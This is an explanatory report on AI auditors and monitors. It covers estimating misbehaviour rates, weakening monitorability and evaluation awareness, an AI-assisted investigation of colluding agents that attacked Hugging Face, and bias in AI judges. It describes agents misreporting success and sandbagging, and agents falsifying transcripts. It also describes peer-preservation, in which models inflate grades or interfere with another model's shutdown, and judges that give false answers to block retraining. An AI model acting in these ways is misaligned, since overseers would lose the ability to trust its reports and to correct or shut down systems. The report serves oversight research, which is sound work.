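An auditor that raises many false alarms can still help the developer estimate how many transcripts are bad. The developer may not need to know which ones. For instance, it mainly needs the number to decide whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one.

Call the true share of bad transcripts *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. The share of transcripts that the auditor flags, *q*, is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

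*q* = *d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the auditor flagged 5.93% of the transcripts, so the estimate is (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 1%, which matches the true rate. The developer doesn't know which flags are false, but it knows roughly how many to expect and can subtract them. Hall and Thompson therefore consider the auditors extremely useful for measuring how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

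But the formula needs an accurate false-positive rate. If the real rate were 5.5% and the developer still assumed 5%, it would estimate that 1.5% of the transcripts were bad. If the real rate were 4%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Testing an auditor on 1,014 harmless transcripts, the number that METR reviewed, gives a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points on a 5% false-positive rate, which is more than the 1% the developer is trying to measure.

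The developer would do better to check a random sample of the flags. If people read 600 of the 5,930 flagged transcripts, they should find about 99 real cases. Scaling up gives an estimate that roughly 0.8% to 1.2% of all transcripts are bad. At ten minutes per transcript, this takes 100 hours instead of 1,000. The estimate still depends on the detection rate, which might be lower on the shop's transcripts than on MALT, for example if many of them are in other languages. If the auditor caught only 80% of the bad transcripts, the developer would estimate about 0.8% instead of 1%.

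Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI auditor to count misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. The auditor found severe attempts to get around monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't get to work. To build the auditor, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Fable draft detailed criteria for each behaviour, rewrote them by hand where necessary, and tried them on 100 random sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then sceptically reviewed the cases the auditor had flagged as severe. This review should have removed many false alarms, but it couldn't find cases the auditor had missed, so the true rates could well be higher than 2%.

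For the same reason, UK AISI treats its own counts of cheating in evaluations as lower bounds. It estimated how much its monitor missed by running the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This check is sensible, but cases that people found may also be easier for a monitor to find.

Finding a few very serious incidents is much harder than estimating a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the AI search behind that scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million,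 which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but the test is small. An auditor that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic had also already found these four, so they may not be typical of any incidents it missed.

The first search failed because some relevant transcripts never reached the auditor. Tests like MALT don't measure this kind of miss. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say that AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally. They propose that independent evaluators work inside each developer and separately check several claims about its monitors, including that they cover every place where agents run and that they would detect a rogue agent.

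### Why detection could get harder

Auditors currently benefit from agents writing down much of their reasoning. In *Loss of Oversight*, the full report of AISI's interview study, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call this text the most informative signal for monitoring and think it is under significant pressure. They also rated how likely and how damaging various ways of losing oversight would be before AI fully automates AI research, using "likely" to mean a 55–75% chance.

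Some researchers think that watching only an agent's actions gives basic oversight where a harmful action is obvious, but isn't sufficient. Tools that examine a model's internal computations could eventually help. Developers have begun to use simple ones in some products, but the more advanced ones are still too immature for most safety-critical work.

By December 2026 the institute had its own test results. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. One measure was how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models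 the institute had tested before was about six minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. As the underlying models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they do write. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. METR's auditors depended on written reasoning mostly to detect sandbagging, which they already caught least often, so sandbagging is probably the kind of misbehaviour that will become harder to catch.

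A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can use their awareness of being tested to appear less dangerous than they are. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an AI investigator looks at the model's internal computations and a judge decides whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models.

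Even an auditor that catches all misbehaviour in tests will underestimate the risk if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs that it takes to be real and 0.2% of runs that it suspects are tests, and it suspects 96% of the tests. It will misbehave in about 0.27% of test runs, so the audit will make it look about seven times safer than it will be with customers, assuming it takes their requests to be real.

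### Where experts disagree

The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about how serious these problems will become. One disagreement is over whether models that reason entirely in internal states will become the dominant kind.

They also disagreed about how much it would matter if auditors could no longer read a model's written reasoning. It would matter less if watching actions were enough, provided software could also block or undo the suspicious ones. That is more plausible for an agent that might delete a database than for one that might sandbag, because a model that deliberately underperforms takes no single harmful action that software could block.

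Another dispute is over training models to support oversight, for instance by being more open about their reasoning. A model might learn to be open in general, or only in situations that resemble its training. Many of the experts thought this training could become central to oversight with enough effort, but most of the methods are at an early stage.

The experts also disagreed about whether runs staged to elicit misbehaviour are meaningful evidence of how a model will behave in real use. AISI and Anthropic have disagreed similarly about actual results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Claude Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

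Researchers can investigate this by changing how aware a model is of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that reducing awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and increasing it led to less, which suggests that models behave well in tests at least partly because they recognise them. The size of the effect probably varies between models. cheema complains that Anthropic published how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed its behaviour.

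## What happened when AI investigated a real AI incident?

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour. They had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI, which helped them work out the main events in six days. But the AI also made mistakes that they took a while to notice. It sometimes played down misconduct, and nobody knows how much it missed.

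### How the investigation worked

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. It didn't pay them, but it supplied about $400,000 in computing credit.

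The transcripts alone contain about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), an opinion piece on the news site Semafor. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read them.

The researchers handed the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This model had itself taken part in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. Most of the others ran an internal research model that OpenAI had since locked away, so the researchers couldn't question it. Safety filters at first got in the way of analysing material about hacking, until OpenAI switched them off. (Hugging Face had also had difficulty getting AI help with its own investigation.)

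GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces to find out, for example, whether any agent had tried to warn a human. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up the context and wrote a report, which the researchers checked as best they could. The researchers ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set of transcripts.

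The researchers still had a lot to read, though less than before. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The researchers didn't have time to make much use of the results from three of the twelve sweeps. One of these looked for agents evading security checks, so the researchers relied on an earlier sweep of about 285 transcripts for that topic.

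OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The researchers couldn't assess the company's safeguards or ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact the report, though the researchers say the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They admit that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when they made some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

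### Mistakes that took time to notice

The first limitation Wijk and colleagues describe is that the AI analysts probably made errors nobody caught. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure for an early draft, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for anything interesting found some real conflicts between agents, but it also produced many claims that didn't hold up when the researchers checked them.

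The analysts' first sweep for deception also missed that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. A later sweep specifically for tampering found 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total, but the researchers found several cases it had missed, so the true number is probably higher.

Knowing what to ask helped the investigation. Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, points out that people who have a model read documents get answers to the questions they gave it, but miss the new questions they would have thought of while reading the documents themselves. In this case, follow-up work on an earlier sweep led to the new question about tampering, but only on the third visit.

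The researchers could measure the analysts' accuracy on a few narrow tasks. On the second visit, they had an analyst trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, to see how complete the researchers' transcripts were. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst traced three of them. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six, so the analyst had missed half of those it could have traced. Six cases are too few for a reliable miss rate, but this is a poor result on a task with a definite right answer.

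On the third visit, the researchers had a much fuller set of transcripts and told the analyst to try other methods if it failed. The analyst found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. AI also helped build a method for estimating when each action took place. The researchers tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and comparing them with its estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours.

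These checks make the report's basic chronology fairly credible. They support its claims about motives much less, because there were no known true motives to compare the analysts' answers with.

Some of the confusion also came from missing data. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered a bit over 90%. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team's understanding changed greatly once it had the fuller set, and that it understood several key parts only on the last day.

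### "Approval from the board"

The second limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive.

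The researchers then asked a second AI analyst to review the behaviour. It replied that the first analyst might have overstated how concerning the episode was, since the agent had the board's approval and, as far as the agent knew, might also have had the code owner's. The "board" was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compares the second analyst's reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

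The second opinion made the account worse. Both analysts ran the same model, so they were probably prone to missing the same things. A person who knew what the board was would have seen the problem immediately.

Wijk and colleagues saw neither analyst plainly lying and had no specific evidence that either had understated the deception on purpose, so the incident doesn't establish that the analysts were covering for a fellow AI. The agents constantly treated the board as an authority, and a model that has just read a very long transcript may pick up its assumptions along with its vocabulary. The researchers also worried that the analysts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which doesn't fit well with an attempt to protect them. One anecdote can't settle whether models are lenient towards other AIs, but controlled experiments can test it.

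Whatever the cause, the slant makes some findings more trustworthy than others. The report concludes that the agents often knew they were doing something unintended, which an overly charitable analyst would tend to miss, and the researchers quote the agents' own reasoning as evidence. There is more reason to doubt the conclusion that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks, because an overly charitable analyst would report this even if it were false. The researchers accept that their sweeps can't rule out stronger cases.

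### Could the analysts have lied?

The third limitation is that the investigation had no protection against deliberate deception by its own analysts. The researchers noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected any. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and the researchers thought reading about this might make collusion more salient to it. Greenblatt still saw no strong reason to believe the analysts would try to sabotage the investigation.

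Sloan imagines a sneaky model that claims to have read all the messages and found nothing. Checking quotations wouldn't expose it, because its report would contain none. An honest analyst that overlooked something would produce the same report, so findings that something didn't happen are the hardest to trust.

For instance, the sweep for agents warning humans found three to six that considered doing so and none that did. If the sweep catches 80% of real warnings, which is only a guess, and just one agent had sent a warning, there would be a one in five chance of missing it. The sweep is therefore fairly good evidence that warnings were very rare, but not that there were none.

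A model from another developer might have helped, since it would probably have made somewhat different mistakes and would have had no role in the attack to play down. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning. OpenAI might well have refused, since it allowed the researchers to publish only thirty direct quotations from that reasoning.

### Did AI come up short?

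A common reply to warnings about rogue AI is that people will have plenty of AI on their side too. Albergotti argues that this idea "came up short" in a real test, and that building adequate tools for overseeing AI may take investment on a scale that only governments can support.

The case shows that a model as capable as the agents it examines isn't automatically a good overseer of them. Greenblatt says much the same, and half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or modelling an adversary. Working out what hundreds of colluding agents were doing takes a lot of judgement about adversaries.

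But the AI investigated this attack after it had ended. That provides much less evidence about whether AI could have stopped the attack, because OpenAI wasn't running its AI monitoring on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this judgement about its own product, in hindsight, after expanding its monitoring in response to the incident. OpenAI also found that another model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack transcripts it tested. Those runs were already known to be bad, so this result doesn't provide a false-positive rate.

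On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the activity to agents that were already exchanging messages without permission, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. Better AI monitoring wouldn't have helped much if people had responded to its alerts in the same way.

The researchers are more favourable to AI, writing that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without it in the time they had. This is hard to dispute, since three people working for six days could have read well under 1% of the transcripts. Using AI was much better than not using it under those constraints.

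This doesn't show that the constraints were reasonable. The researchers believe that a competent person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. With more people and time, the researchers could have checked more of the AI's work, even if they still couldn't have read everything.

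The two verdicts are compatible because Albergotti compares the investigation with what people would need to keep powerful AI in check, while the researchers compare it with what they could have done alone. Anyone facing a similar incident now should use AI to investigate it, but shouldn't treat the resulting account as complete.

### What one case can't show

There is no full list of what the agents did, so nobody can calculate what share of the misconduct the analysts found. The detection rates from labelled transcripts can't be used as an estimate, because those tests involved much simpler cases. Nobody repeated the investigation with a different model, which might have been less credulous or made the same mistakes.

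The researchers also couldn't test their explanations by experiment. They had no access to the main model, so they had to infer why it acted as it did from what it had written. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such tests could have shown whether agents still joined the attack when, for example, their tasks were solvable.

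Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of understanding incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to help people understand them. One incident can't establish that trend, but several things that made this one easier to understand may not last. For example, the agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, and they generally weren't much more capable than people.

People could measure at least some of what the AI analysts miss. An average transcript from the incident is about as long as eight novels and would take about 60 hours to read. Ten people who hadn't seen the AI's account could read twenty randomly chosen transcripts in about three weeks, then compare their findings with it. The researchers read some random passages, but a passage isn't enough to judge whether a summary of the whole run is fair. Twenty transcripts would be too few to catch rare events, but they should show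 whether the analysts regularly leave out or soften common kinds of misconduct.

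## Are AI overseers impartial towards other AIs?

AI overseers often aren't impartial, but there is little evidence so far that they are loyal to other AIs simply because they are AIs. They tend to make the same mistakes as the systems they check, and some give higher scores to work that resembles their own. In experiments, they have also given false grades when an honest grade would have gotten another model shut down or retrained.

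Suppose the online shop's coding agent deletes a failing test and reports success. One auditor might overlook the deletion because it would also have thought the test unnecessary. Another might notice the deletion but score the run generously because the code looks like its own. A third might understand what happened but leave it out of the report so that the shop keeps the agent running. The shop gets a clean report in all three cases, but fixing one of these failures may not fix the others.

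### What a second auditor adds

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of bad transcripts. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is

*P*(both miss) = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each auditor misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as much as with independent auditors. Out of 1,000 bad transcripts, the first auditor misses 200. An independent second auditor would catch 160 of those, but the correlated one catches only 80. At a correlation of 1 it would catch none.

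Auditors that fail in different places catch more problems, but they also give people more to check. If each of two auditors wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts and the shop checks everything that either one flags, it will check 9.75% of the harmless transcripts when their false alarms are independent and about 7.4% when their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

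Counting how often two models agree doesn't answer this, because accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. If each is right half the time, both will be right on only 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

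*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same answer, averaged over all questions. Models give each possible answer a probability, so the measure multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and adds up the products. Two nearly undecided models therefore don't count as completely disagreeing just because they slightly favor different answers.

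Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For questions with *n* options, it is

*a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The second part covers questions that both get wrong, on which independent models would pick the same wrong option once in *n* − 1 times. A *κ* of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a *κ* of 1 means that they always agree.

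The two auditors in the example choose between "bad" and "harmless", so *n* is 2. On the bad transcripts, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. They both miss 12% and both catch 72%, so they actually agree on 84%. That gives *κ* = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, the same as the correlation.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models answering multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend held across subjects, and question difficulty explained little of it.

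*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them.

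Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated models. This hardly matters for oversight, since a fault that fools every auditor goes undetected regardless of why it fools them. Errors in the answer key matter more. As models improve, these errors probably account for a larger share of the models' apparent mistakes, and accurate models would agree on those questions because their answers are correct.

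Both studies also used models that are now old, and exam questions are quite different from transcripts of misbehaviour. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had newer models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against a list of criteria, which is closer to an overseer's job. They compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. One might expect graders that work so differently to make different mistakes.

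The graders mostly made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 items on which Jev had most confidently disagreed with human grades, and checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had graded them. The language models gave Jev's wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. This baseline already allows for graders sharing a tendency to be too strict on a particular criterion. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated almost as many of the mistakes.

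Combining the graders therefore helped little. When a decision model graded the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to one of the cheaper language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader. Juries that used the median grade were never clearly better than their best member.

The study didn't include the companies' top models, and the human grades are debatable. Of the 72 confident Jev errors on items that several people had graded, 62 were on items where the graders disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. Even so, a developer that counts three matching AI verdicts as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

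### When shared mistakes look like favouritism

An AI judge (a model that scores other models' answers) can favour similar models without having any preference for them. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. That model, acting as judge, gives credit for a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer wrong if its own answer was wrong.

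Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives other models a point for each answer that matches its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 5 that the judge gets wrong. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and on 9 of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge therefore awards the weaker model 55 + 9 = 64 points, four too many. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong. It receives 78 points for the questions they both get right and about 5 for shared mistakes, for a total of about 83, seven too few.

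Kim and colleagues found that many AI judges inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and marked down stronger ones. This bias is a problem when a developer uses such a judge to check whether a new model is better than the old one.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges graded free-text answers as correct or incorrect without an answer key. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a larger model in Meta's Llama family, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 39 models, the judges' scores correlated with the models' CAPA similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble capable judges and deserve high scores. After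 controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing how capable it is.

### Do judges prefer their own kind of work?

An AI judge might give high scores to its own company's models because those models are good, so researchers have to account for quality before concluding that the judge favors them.

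In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between pairs of answers, then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. No judge assessed its own answers, so any it saw from its own family came from a different model. The table gives the average support for each family, with a win counting as 100% and a tie as 50%.

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
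|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The Yi and Qwen judges were equally biased towards their own families. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers about half the time, which seems fair in isolation, but the other judges preferred them much less often. The usual method, which compares how one judge treats different families, would have made Qwen look like the only seriously biased judge.

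Judges' preference for answers from their own model family was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. It didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues accounted for which answers people preferred, although their human labellers often disagreed. Familiarity seems to explain part of the preference. Each word or word fragment in answers from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as in other answers, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

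The four families are from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, which removed writing style as a clue. All ten models then scored the selections without being told which model had made each one.

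Several models gave their own selections higher scores, but mostly because the selections were good. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections more than a point higher on a seven-point scale, and nearly every other judge also ranked them highly. After controlling for quality and each judge's strictness, and setting aside two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the researchers found no overall self-preference.

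The judges then received a label, sometimes false, saying that a selection was either their own or another language model's. The same selection scored about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's, whichever model had made it, and all ten judges had this bias.

These results are compatible with those of Awuni and colleagues, because a judge can't favour familiar wording when every candidate uses the same sentences. They suggest that recent models have no general tendency to favour their own choices, but they provide little evidence about whether these models prefer their own style of code or prose.

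The bias can be much larger when a model checks what it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as something a user had submitted, or as the model's own earlier turn. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn, and in one setting this made them five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier turn.

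Just telling the model that it had written the code had little effect in these tests, whereas Chae and colleagues found that a label alone had an effect. The tasks may explain the difference. Judging the originality of a set of story ingredients is more a matter of taste than judging whether a patch works, so a label can sway the score more easily.

Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was strongest for actions the model had just taken itself, and weak or absent for actions that researchers had copied from elsewhere. Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of copied examples, so their tests could make a self-checking agent look reliable when it isn't.

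### When a bad grade means shutdown

An overseer might also recognise a fault but misreport it to protect the system it is judging. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done honestly. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model without being told to, a behaviour called peer-preservation.

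In one task, the model under test had to score 20 of another agent's answers against a benchmark. The fictional company would retire the agent if its score was too low, and the answers were bad enough that an honest grader would have to fail it. In another, the model had to grade the agent on a year of financial results, and the lowest grade would lead to shutdown. The models learned from files or notes how well they had worked with the agent before. They often inflated its grade. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

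The models also took more drastic steps than inflating grades to prevent a shutdown, and the often-quoted rate of up to 99% comes from one of these steps. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown itself in nearly every trial involving an agent it had worked well with. The models protected cooperative agents more strongly, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly and argued that shutting the agent down would be unethical. This is less worrying, because a company can respond to an open refusal by giving the job to someone else.

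The scenarios are artificial, and models may play along with a story about another model facing shutdown. Kahn mentions earlier Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped resisting their own shutdown once the instructions no longer stressed the importance of their goal. According to Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, its instructions contained no such language, so that explanation doesn't seem to apply. But Song also said the team doesn't know why the models protect their peers. The possibilities include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm.

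### Is it solidarity between AIs?

Other researchers repeated the core experiments later in 2026 with five of the eight models. In most scenarios, they confirmed that models protect other agents and do so more when the two have worked well together, but they couldn't confirm the size of the effect. The rates they measured for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again, so Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

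The replication then tested whether models protect AIs in particular. The researchers gave four models the same history of working with a colleague, but said the colleague was a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, with no significant difference.

If the models were acting out of solidarity with other AIs, they should have protected the AI more. More likely, they are reluctant to give a grade that will seriously harm a colleague of any kind, or they are playing the part of someone who is. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers ran only about 50 trials per condition. If a model misbehaves in about half of them, a comparison of that size could miss a difference of nearly 20 percentage points. But the result shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who claims that AIs are taking each other's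 side, including those who claim this about the AI analysts that adopted the attacking agents' point of view in the Hugging Face investigation.

Biased grading is as serious a concern as before. Suppose the shop retires any agent that scores below 70, and one that deserves 62 gets 72. The shop then keeps an agent it should have retired, whether the extra ten points come from loyalty, pity or role-playing. Because the models are more lenient towards agents they have worked well with, an agreeable agent may also outrank a more competent one. If the shop uses the same model to review its staff, those scores will probably be inflated too.

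*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that AI judges can change a grade because of what will happen after it. The researchers gave AI judges transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with either mass surveillance or an experiment meant to distress AI models. The judges had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

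Claude Mythos Preview was asked to judge transcripts. When told that the correct answer would be used to train certain refusals out of future models, it gave the false answer 85.6% of the time. When told that the false answer would be used this way instead, it gave the false answer only 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so incompetence can't explain the change. In some cases the judge wrote the correct answer in its reasoning before giving the false one.

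The judges seem to have been defending a kind of behaviour they approved of, rather than the model that behaved that way. Models from other companies gave the false answer only 1% to 14% of the time, but this doesn't mean they are more honest in general. Lynch and colleagues picked 18 transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, and didn't look equally hard for issues that would tempt the others.

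### Auditors from different developers

Using auditors from several companies, the most obvious remedy, reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. On the leaderboard where models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, Kim and colleagues estimated that being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points, after accounting for accuracy. The difference was about seven points on the other leaderboard. The graders that repeated Jev's mistakes also came from three different companies.

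A mixed panel should do more to offset judges' preferences and values, which differ between developers. In Awuni and colleagues' tests, changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel. A developer worried that Claude judges would protect a Claude model's refusals could add a judge from OpenAI or Google, though that judge may also favor causes of its own.

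To reduce shared mistakes, a developer would do better to choose the second auditor by testing how much it catches of what the first one misses. Suppose the first auditor misses 20 of 100 known bad transcripts. One candidate misses only 10, but all 10 are among those 20, so the pair misses 10. Another candidate misses 30, but only 5 of them are among those 20, so the pair misses 5. The second candidate is the better partner, even though it misses more transcripts on its own.

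Comparing possible partners for an auditor takes a lot of labelled examples, because the comparison depends on the cases the auditor misses. METR's dataset has only about a hundred natural cases of reward hacking, so an auditor that catches 98% of them misses about two. Developers would need hundreds of cases that their current auditor gets wrong.

### Hiding who did the work, and what the grade is for

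Hiding identities takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. If a judge isn't told whose work it is scoring, a label can't bias the score. Showing the judge an action in a new conversation also avoids much of its leniency towards its own earlier turns. The shop's agent therefore shouldn't approve its own repair at the end of the same session. If the same model does the checking, it should be a fresh copy in a new session. Graders also shouldn't receive notes about how pleasant an agent was to work with, since these could bias the score too.

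But removing the name from a piece of work doesn't remove its style, so a judge may still favour familiar text. Even in the story experiment, where all the wording was fixed, a simple program could correctly identify about half the time which of the ten models had made a selection.

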